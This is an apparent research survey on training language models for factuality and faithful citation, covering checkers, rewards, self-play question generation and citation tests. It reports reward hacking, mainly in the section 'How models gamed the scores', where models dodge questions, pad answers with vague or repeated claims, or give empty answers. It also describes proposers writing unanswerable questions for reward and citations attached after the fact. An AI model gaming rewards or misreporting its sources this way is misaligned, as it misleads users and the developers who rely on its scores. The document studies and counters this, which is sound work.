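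A model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models to solve maths problems and then tested how well they could judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy barely changed, at about 46%, while the middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2% and the largest one's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training the models to judge solutions worked better, giving accuracies of 62% to 70%, and it improved their problem solving about as much as training on the problems did. But this training needs reference answers to mark the models' verdicts right or wrong.

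### Testing a citation by taking it away

Huang and colleagues suggest that future systems could do without an outside entailment model by using signals from the language model itself. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to do this for citations. Their model answers a question about a long document and cites individual sentences. For each statement it then samples up to ten alternative sets of citations, and scores each set by

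log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)

A good citation is both sufficient, meaning the statement stays likely when the model is given only the cited text, and necessary, meaning the statement becomes unlikely when that text is removed. Suppose the model assigns "the canal opened in 1869" a probability of 0.45 given only the cited sentence, and 0.05 given the document without it. The score is log(0.45/0.05), or 2.2. If another sentence in the document also gives the date, removing the cited one makes little difference, and the score drops to about zero unless the model cites both.

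Chuang and colleagues replaced each set of citations with the best-scoring one, left the statements unchanged, and trained the model to prefer the new version to the old. With 2,000 documents and questions, average citation F1 on five test sets rose from 73.8 to 77.9. GPT-4o graded the results and had no part in the training, so this result avoids the problem of using the same judge for both.

The best-scoring citations tended to be longer, so a model could have learned simply to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. This seems to have worked only partly, since the average citation still grew from 84 tokens to 106.

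SelfCite doesn't choose between answers, so it avoids START's loss of content but also can't reject a bad answer. An unsupported statement stays in the training data with the best citation the model could find.

AGREE's citations are post-rationalized, so a support check accepts them whether the model relied on the passage or remembered the fact. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested for reliance directly in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave a model a question and a piece of information that pointed to an answer, such as a retrieved passage or a suggestion from the user. If the model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked four more times. The model had relied on the information if the answer appeared at most once, and would have given the answer anyway if it appeared three or four times.

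The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own responses, changing only a final line that names what the answer relied on. On questions that included a user's suggestion, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at reporting what it relied on from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.86. Eleven leading models that were only prompted scored between 0.50 and 0.66. A model trained with the labels shuffled between examples stayed at chance, so the improvement came from more than learning the format.

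This test can disagree sharply with a support check. If a model can give the date the Suez Canal opened without a source, it should report that it relied on nothing, even when its input includes an encyclopedia entry that supports the answer. The citation is more useful to a reader who wants to check the date, but a reader who wants to know whether the answer is independent evidence or a repeat of the web page needs the report of what the model relied on.

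## Checking answers that carry no citations: filter, preference pair or reward

A model that answers closed-book gives no passage to check, but developers can still use retrieval to train it. A separate checker searches for documents and compares them with the answer, and its verdicts determine what the model learns. The model never sees the documents, so any benefit must come as fewer mistakes when it answers from memory.

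### Scoring an answer claim by claim

START's filter rejects an answer if one statement lacks support. A rule that strict would reject nearly every long closed-book answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and count how many of them a chosen source supports:

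score = supported facts / all facts

A model's FActScore is its average over the prompts it answers, so refusing to answer doesn't lower it. Min and colleagues had models write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Human annotators gave ChatGPT 58.3%, and its score fell from about 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. An automated version estimated models' scores with an error of less than 2%, but an accurate average is weak evidence that the verdicts on single facts are correct.

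A fact in an answer can be marked unsupported just because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts that annotators had marked unsupported in answers from the search engine Perplexity. For about a quarter of them, no single sentence contradicted the fact, and the annotators had often chosen the label because the page didn't mention it. One was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true.

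Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extended the method beyond biographies. VeriScore skips advice, opinions and fiction, and extracts only claims that someone could verify. It searches Google for each claim and has a language model compare the claim with up to ten results. If S of an answer's T claims have support, then

precision = S/T

recall = min(S/K, 1)

where K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as it does for citations. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.9 but an F1 of only 0.6, while one with 18 out of 30 has a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.72. A developer who trains on precision alone therefore favours the short answer.

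### Ranking a model's own samples

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used FActScore to build training data without human labels. The researchers had Llama 1, a small open model, generate ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and scored each one. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a preference pair. The researchers then trained Llama models on the pairs with DPO, which START also used. They did the same with answers to medical questions.

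They also built a second set of pairs without retrieval. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This measures how sure the model is, not whether it is right. If 18 of 20 answers gave 1859 as the opening year of the Suez Canal, the claim would score 0.9, although the canal opened in 1869.

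The table shows the results for Llama 2, with the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer.

| | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

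On biographies, using the model's own confidence removed as many errors as checking against Wikipedia. A model trained with a factuality check may therefore learn mostly to leave out claims it is unsure of, which requires no documents. Retrieval had a clearer advantage on medical questions, and only training on the pairs ranked by FActScore increased the number of correct facts.

These test results are also FActScore scores, which could favour a model trained on FActScore pairs. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check answers from Llama 1 before and after that training. On biographies, the human scores rose by 26 points and FActScore by 25. On medical questions, the human scores rose by 18 points and FActScore by 27, so the human checks supported only about two-thirds of the medical gain measured by FActScore.

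Later researchers have tried to measure a model's confidence more directly. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity as it writes, and uses their scores to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful statements. Combined with best-of-32 sampling, this reduced hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) by 58%.

### A reward for answers without contradictions

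Tian and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the checker must be fast enough to score them as the model produces them. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed such a check, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used it to train the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

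1. GPT-4.1 selects prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, where the recorded response contains facts that can be checked.
2. Before training starts, a program searches Google using the recorded response and saves up to ten web pages. It drops any prompt with fewer than three.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt without seeing the pages.
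4. For each answer, a word-matching program picks the eight most relevant extracts from the saved pages.
5. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside the extracts. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

Saving the pages in advance and checking the whole answer at once made verification two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. But the saved pages match what an OpenAI model wrote, so they may not cover a claim that only the new model makes.

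The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight answers pass, each gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

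A penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence, limits how far training can go. The goal is to maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is a constant that the developer sets. The ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Every accepted answer gets the same reward, so its probability grows by the same factor. The ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a proof that answers with errors become less likely while the relative frequencies of error-free answers stay the same. This should help the model keep its style and other abilities. In practice, "error-free" means that Qwen3-32B found no contradiction, so a false answer that passes the check is reinforced as much as a true one. Short answers also pass more often than long ones, as they do under a strict support filter,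 so the model may learn to write shorter answers.

### One model, four uses of retrieval

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with three ways of training on VeriScore's verdicts. For fine-tuning, they chose from eight answers the one with the highest share of supported claims. For DPO, they paired answers of similar length that differed widely in that share. For GRPO, they used the share as a reward.

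The table gives hallucination rates for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims that the retrieved documents do not support, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about varied subjects. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judges the answers better than another model's, after adjusting for length.

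| Training | Check | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight | VeriScore | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | Search for contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Fine-tuning, preference pairs and the first reward all rely on VeriScore, so the differences between them come from how the researchers used its verdicts. Binary RAR changes the check as well as the form of the reward. The researchers also trained with it for about 2,000 steps, but stopped the VeriScore reward run at 1,000 because the model's other abilities were getting worse. The difference between 40.6 and 37.5 is therefore hard to interpret, and nearly all of it comes from biographies. Binary RAR's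 advantage is much clearer on short answers and AlpacaEval.

The test used different models from training and a stricter rule, under which a claim counted as correct only if it had support. Binary RAR's gains are therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting Qwen3-32B's mistakes.

### Why the filter taught so little

Fine-tuning on the best of eight answers lowered the hallucination rate by only one point, whereas fine-tuning on START's filtered samples had greatly improved a model's citations. One reason is that picking the best of eight is a much weaker filter. START accepted an answer only if every statement had support, while the best of eight closed-book answers can still contain many errors, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all of them.

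The two tasks also differ in what a good example can teach. Citing well is a general skill of reading the documents, reporting what they contain and naming the right one, so an example about canals can help with a question about comets. A correct date of birth in one biography doesn't help the model get anyone else's right. The habit of leaving out doubtful claims can carry over to other biographies, but a single good answer doesn't show what the model left out.

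A retrieval check can reward lucky guesses. If a model guesses a birthplace correctly, the claim passes, and fine-tuning on it encourages the model to guess. This may explain why Newman and colleagues found, in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), that models were most accurate after training on text they had generated themselves, filtered by their own judgement of what was true rather than by an external check.

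Preference pairs and rewards also use the bad answers, which a filter discards. When one answer includes a false claim and another omits it, DPO makes the first less likely. Reinforcement learning checks the model's latest answers, so it can also correct errors that appear or persist during training. In principle, an all-or-nothing filter with unlimited samples could approach the same ideal solution as Binary RAR, since both favour the original model's accepted answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not try fine-tuning with their binary check, explaining that many prompts produce only passes or only failures, which makes collecting the data inefficient.

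Filtering worked better in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from Meta. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the best of ten answers raised its average precision across six test sets from 45.0% to 55.9%, but reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. The same examples also taught the model to reason at length before answering, so the filter may not account for the whole gain in precision. Adding preference pairs raised precision to 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% Meta reached with reinforcement learning. The large gap between pairs and rewards for Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't always occur.

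### Supported, or merely not contradicted

VeriScore accepts a claim only if the search results support it. Binary RAR accepts everything the saved pages do not contradict. Suppose a model writes four claims about the Suez Canal:

| Claim | True? | Retrieved pages | "Supported" | "No contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1869. | Yes | Give the year | Pass | Pass |
| Empress Eugénie of France attended the opening. | Yes | Silent | Fail | Pass |
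| Workers planted 10,000 palm trees along its banks. | Made up | Silent | Fail | Pass |
| It has six locks. | No | Describe a canal without locks | Fail | Fail |

The answer has a precision of 1/4 under VeriScore and gets a reward of 0 under Binary RAR. Removing the claim about the locks raises the precision to 1/3 and the binary reward to 1. Removing the claim about the palm trees as well raises the precision to 1/2, and also removing the one about the empress raises it to 1, while the binary reward stays at 1. The support rule therefore lowers the score as much for the true claim about the empress as for the invented one about the trees, and the contradiction rule doesn't lower it for either.

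The support rule and the contradiction rule disagree mostly about claims that the search results neither support nor contradict. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported. At these rates, the support rule would pass 55% of claims and the contradiction rule 97%.

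If a reward requires every claim in an answer to pass, it almost has to use the lenient rule. If the 320 claims are typical and errors are independent, a ten-claim answer has a 75% chance of passing the lenient rule, which requires that no claim be contradicted, but only a 0.25% chance of passing the strict rule, which requires that every claim be supported. Under the strict rule, nearly every long answer would get zero, so the model could earn a reward only by making very few claims.

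Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested an all-or-nothing reward on prompts with and without source documents. An answer received 1 only if no sentence was unsupported or contradicted. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that passed rose from 21% to 41%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. The answers' coverage of a checklist of points that a good answer should include also fell, from 0.459 to 0.334. For a model based on Llama 8B, coverage fell by more than half. Rewarding coverage separately, whether or not the answer passed, prevented this drop in coverage, but fewer answers were fully supported than under the all-or-nothing reward.

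Binary RAR does not directly reward removing an invented claim that the pages neither support nor contradict, yet the number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 21 to 5. A plausible reason is that the model cannot predict which of its guesses a page will contradict, so the safest policy is to guess less often. This pressure would disappear on subjects where the pages seldom contradict anything.

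### How models gamed the scores

A factuality score can rise because a model has stopped answering the question. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both precision and detail.

They measured the problem by changing the reward, which in full is

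S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × preference

The second term increases the reward for answers with more supported claims. The preference term is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B on the six test sets.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
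|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best factuality scores but the worst answers. Adding the preference term lowered precision by only a point or two compared with rewarding precision alone, and it made the answers better than the original model's.

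Trivially true statements cause a similar problem. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with the VeriScore reward wrote vague, high-level statements, which helps explain why it fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval. In an earlier paper, *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), a model rewarded for factuality began to repeat itself, an even easier way to earn the reward. When the researchers also rewarded varied wording, it left its explanations unfinished. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) proposes removing trivial sentences by testing whether the question alone is enough to establish them, but warns that common defences tend to move the problem elsewhere.

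Binary RAR is vulnerable too. With β at 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradict anything. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But Chen, Asai and colleagues list 0.001 as the setting for their main 8B model, so the safe value may depend on the model or on when training stops. They stopped a run if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which probably helped.

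Three intermediate designs were less successful. Rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims led to accurate but less relevant statements. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50% still made the answers worse, and so did asking the checker for a score from 0 to 10. Neither accepting uncontradicted claims nor using a binary score was enough by itself, and the version that worked combined both with a judgement of the whole answer.

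At the chosen settings, the model's average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This count does not show whether the remaining facts are the most important ones, and it leaves out true claims that the documents did not support.

On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", which also earns a reward of 1. It declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Training taught it when to decline, but almost no new facts. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, compared with 20.2% before training.

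In *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the Chinese AI company Baichuan describes using claim verification to train its medical model. The company warns that simply penalizing the share of false claims encourages gaming in long answers. It therefore gives redundant claims less weight and adjusts the size of the factuality penalty according to how well the answer performs the medical task.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

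Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both rewards and measured VeriScore's F1, which also penalises answers with too few supported claims. The figures are averages over five test sets, and the last row shows the paper's own method.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
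| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Labelled reasoning | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama but did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B, the model on which Binary RAR had first succeeded. The change of measure can't fully explain this. If 20 supported claims count as a complete biography, the original claim counts imply that F1 rose from about 35 to 51, whereas Luo and colleagues found a change from 39.9 to 40.1 on biographies. The training prompts and settings may have differed in ways that matter, but the original large gains on Qwen3-8B now look less dependable.

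In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic. They reproduced five methods, including Meta's but not Binary RAR, and compared them on Llama 3.1 8B. None fully matched its published results, and there was almost no meaningful improvement over the untrained model on the shared tests. This is weak evidence against Meta's method, however, because their run used only a tenth of the original training, and Luo and colleagues got a clear gain from a VeriScore reward on the same model.

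*FLAME* (2024), one of the five, ranks answers by FActScore to make preference pairs and uses a separate score for instructions that don't call for facts. Amatya and colleagues reproduced its gain in factuality with a 70-billion-parameter model, but not its claim that helpfulness doesn't suffer. In their experiment, a judge preferred the factuality-trained model's answers to those of an ordinary trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original.

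Their audit of VeriScore is useful regardless of how long they trained the models. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of the claims that a model trained on this score learns to avoid as hallucinations are therefore supported by the evidence. The choice of source mattered even more. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the precision of long answers by about 20 points, a bigger change than any of the five training methods produced.

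Luo and colleagues' own method also uses fine-tuning, but with a more detailed check. The model reasons step by step before it answers, and VeriScore measures how many claims in each step have support. A program then labels each step reliable or unreliable and leaves both in the training text. Self-RAG similarly keeps unsupported sentences with their labels. Finally, GPT-5 edits the answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step.

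In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%. Fine-tuning on the labelled reasoning and edited answers worked better than using either reward on all four models. These examples also show the model which thoughts to leave out, whereas a model trained on the best of eight answers imitates any errors that remain in it.

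## Search agents: checking the question, the answer and the citation

A search agent is a language model that sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and repeats this until it can answer. Developers usually train these agents with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. This training requires thousands of questions that each take several searches to answer and have a trusted reference answer. People write such questions slowly, and the questions soon become too easy as the agent improves.

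Developers have therefore started using models to write the questions too, and must now use retrieval to check that each question makes sense and that its recorded answer is correct. A false answer does more harm here than in ordinary self-training, where it adds one bad example. An agent attempts each question many times, and if the reference answer is false, the training program marks every correct attempt as wrong.

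### A model that sets its own questions

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, had a single model play two roles, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them. One round works like this:

1. The proposer receives a short answer, such as a name, taken from a public training set. It searches up to ten times and writes a question that should have this answer.
2. A simple program discards questions that are empty, very short or contain the answer, and any that the proposer wrote without searching.
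3. The solver receives the question, everything the proposer's searches returned and a few unrelated documents. It cannot search. If its answer doesn't match the starting answer, the program discards the question.
4. The solver receives each surviving question without the documents and tries several times to answer it by searching.
5. Each correct attempt earns the solver a reward of 1. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that failed.

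Both roles use the same weights, so one model learns to write harder questions and to answer them.

Without the third step, the document check, the proposer could earn rewards for questions that don't match their starting answers. Suppose the starting answer is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who led the company that built the Suez Canal, but the proposer asks whose company built the Eiffel Tower. The solver would answer Gustave Eiffel every time, the program would mark every attempt wrong, and the proposer would earn the maximum reward. The document check removes this question because nothing the proposer found would lead the solver to name de Lesseps.

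If a question passes the check, the solver can answer it when given the right pages. If the solver then fails on its own, it probably didn't find those pages, and finding them is the skill that Lu and colleagues want to train. They considered including success at the check in the reward, but found that training on both goals together was inefficient. Instead, they applied rejection sampling to questions rather than answers.

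The proposer can still exploit the check by writing a vague question. Given five biographies, for example, it can write "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which the solver can easily answer from those biographies but not from the open web. The researchers therefore add unrelated documents, whose contents the proposer cannot predict. One of them may describe somebody born earlier, so a vague question may fail the check.

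Earlier self-play systems had a model invent problems from what it already knew, and some used the majority vote of its own answers as the reference. That reference repeats any errors the model has learned. Lu and colleagues argue that documents make a more credible reference and let the proposer ask about things the model doesn't know. However, their experiments compare the document check with no check, not with a majority vote. The method also still relies on some human help, because its starting answers come from questions that other people chose to ask.

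### What the check contributed

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-step questions. The first row averages the model's scores before training, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| | General questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
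| Self-play without the document check | 49.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 | 46.9 |
| Check with one | 58.5 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Check with four | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |
| Check with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

The model learned almost nothing from self-play without the check. Adding the check raised accuracy on general questions by nine points, far more than chance would explain.

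The evidence for adding unrelated documents is weaker. Adding four helped, but adding one didn't, and with seven the model did slightly worse on multi-step questions than before training. Lu and colleagues explain that too many documents confuse the solver during the check. A confused solver rejects sound questions, and those it accepts are probably more often ones with easy-to-spot answers, which would hurt multi-step questions most. But each average has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 3 points, which doesn't include the effect of chance in a single training run. The researchers also chose four because it scored best on these same test sets, so 49.5 may slightly overstate how well the method works.

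Training both roles also mattered. When the researchers trained only the solver, the overall average reached 44.2. The solver soon answered about 90% of the questions correctly and had little left to learn from them. When they trained only the proposer, the average was 41.7.

Models that started with lower scores gained the most. The base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 22.3 to 48.7. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had already trained on human-written questions, rose only from 53.9 to 55.7.

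### What other checks accept

*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a random document instead of a known answer. The proposer follows links between facts from one document to the next, records the chain, and writes a question that should need the whole chain to answer. Each question must then pass four filters. The proposer must have searched and opened enough documents, and its output must be complete. A frozen copy of the original model must judge that the question is valid, the chain is logical and the documents support the answer. The frozen copy must also be unable to answer the question without tools.

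In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) use a separate, much stronger model to write new questions instead of using self-play. They first train an agent on existing questions and pick out 10,000 that it often gets wrong or answers inconsistently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a new question from the documents behind each one. Gemini answers the new question twice, first from those documents and then from the top 40 results of a word-matching search. The program keeps the question if the two answers share enough words.

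| | Search Self-play | SearchMaster | S3-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A known answer | A random document | Documents behind a hard question |
| Who checks | The model in training | A frozen copy of the original model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Accepts a question if | The solver reaches the known answer from the proposer's pages | The checker finds the answer supported but can't give it unaided | Two answers, from the source documents and from search results, agree |
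| What can slip through | Questions that give a searcher nothing to go on | Answers the checker wrongly judges to be supported | Questions that Gemini misreads the same way twice |

The pages in Search Self-play's check come from a proposer that already knew the answer, so passing the check doesn't show that anyone could find those pages starting from the question. S3-R1 searches with the question itself. It would probably reject the question about the earliest-born individual, because a search for those words would not return the five biographies. But it also rejects some sound questions because their evidence shares few words with them, which is true of many good multi-step questions.

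Comparing two answers from one model can also let through questions the model couldn't answer. Gemini is instructed to reply "Answer not found in documents" when it finds nothing, and two such replies match. Anyone copying the method would have to remove those questions separately.

Adding the checked questions to the original training data raised exact-match accuracy from 31.7% to 34.5% on the set the agent had trained on. On CofCA, a set built around counterfactual passages, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 45.5%. Goel and colleagues found that unchecked questions gave worse results and an agent trained only on the new questions did not improve.

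SearchMaster's experiments show that a support check can miss questions that only look complicated. Tan and colleagues had the untrained model write 10,000 questions with an ordinary prompt, and another model, GLM-5, sorted them. It judged 28.7% invalid because they gave away the answer or lacked support. Another 47.1% looked complicated but needed only one lookup. A support check would accept those, since one document does support the answer. The remaining 24.2% needed several documents. Asking the model to write out the chain of evidence first raised that share to 45.6%, and training raised it to 78.6%.

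The reward also discourages easy questions. For a question that some attempts solve and others don't, the proposer receives

0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1)

where h is the number of different searches in the shortest successful attempt. A question that one lucky search can solve earns 0.28, and one that always takes ten searches earns the full 1. Questions that all eight attempts solve, or that none do, earn only 0.2. So unlike the proposer in Search Self-play, this one gains little from an impossible question, and the solver never trains on a question unless at least one attempt has reached the reference answer.

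Self-play with the same filters but a reward based only on the success rate raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard browsing questions, from 30.1% to 45.2%. Adding chains of evidence and the search-depth reward raised it to 57.7%. The model was still opening documents too often, including many it had already read, and a penalty for this raised the score to 60.2%.

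Among questions about facts the model knows, the filter against questions it can answer unaided is more likely to keep those where the documents disagree with the model. Suppose a document wrongly says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the frozen model has learned the correct year, 1869. The model's unaided answer doesn't match the reference, so the question passes the filter as one that requires searching. If the reference answer were correct, the filter would remove the question. The support filter doesn't catch the error, because the document does support 1859.

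### Questions without a single answer

Requests for a long report have no short reference answer to check. Developers instead score reports against a rubric, a list of things a good report should contain, so the rubric itself has to be reliable.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds the rubric and the request from the same evidence. A model splits a topic into subquestions, retrieves documents for each, and splits the subquestions further until it reaches specific points. These points become the rubric, and the model writes a request that covers them. GPT-5.1 then checks that the documents support each point and that the request covers it, and keeps, revises or drops the example. Of about 10,000 examples, 9,064 remained.

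DR Tulu, an agent from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, starts from real requests and searches before it writes the rubric. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, found that searching made rubrics much more specific. Of the points written after a search, 56% stated a particular fact that the report should include, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. Accuracy was high for both, at 97% with search and 94% from memory. Over 500 steps of training, the agent's average score on four tests of long reports rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with searched rubrics and to 55.6 with rubrics from memory. The two kinds of rubric differed mostly in how much they required of a report, so checking a rubric's facts may matter less here than checking a short reference answer.

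### Do right answers teach honest citing?

An agent rewarded for correct answers might also learn to cite its sources properly, since it has to read them closely. It might equally learn post-rationalization, which means attaching a plausible citation once it has the answer. Checking whether the cited source supports the answer can't detect this.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for post-rationalization with a planting test that Wallat and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one after each sentence. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it didn't cite, leave the originally cited passage in place, and ask again. If the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement, its citations depend at least partly on matching words.

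In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. One of the agents, R-Search, also received rewards for steps in its search. The table shows the percentage of cited statements whose citation moved to the altered passage. The first three sets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

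| | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents showed a clear improvement. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only its three-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so training could have cut the rate on Natural Questions from 14% to 10% without the researchers being able to tell. On RAGTruth, the rate started at 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible.

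This result is expected, since the rewards depend only on whether the final answer matches the reference, so an agent is not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also improved the test. Citations to the altered passage mean little unless we know how often the model would have cited it anyway. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation to it in the new answer. The rate was 79% to 90%, compared with 100% when nothing was planted, because they had chosen passages that the original answer cited. In the main version, removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model then repeats its original answer, so the comparison rate is zero.

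Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than the test can show. It shows that a citation can be moved, not that the model ignored the passage it first cited. As the researchers acknowledge, the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages has some reason to cite it. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage either.

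The test also mixes up two faults. The new citation is unrelated to how the model got its answer, and it also fails to support the claim, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't establish which part he plays. A good support check should reject it. If the planted words were "opened in November 1869", the altered passage might support the claim, and a support check would then accept it.

The results also call for caution because the agents learned to run their own searches but received fixed passages here, and Search-R1 declined 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. The results don't rule out that the agents cite better when they choose their own sources.

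### Rewarding the citations

DR Tulu's training includes a reward for citations. A language model splits the report into claims and gives each one two scores:

- Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
- Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.

A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and a recall of 1 if it doesn't need one or 0 if it does. The program combines the two scores into an F1 for each claim. Then

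reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real search result

Here is how a short report would score:

| Claim | Cited text | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | Gives the year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is 193 km long and has no locks. | Describes a canal without locks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Digging began in 1859. | Describes the port of Alexandria | 0 | 0 | 0 |
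| Ships use canals. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

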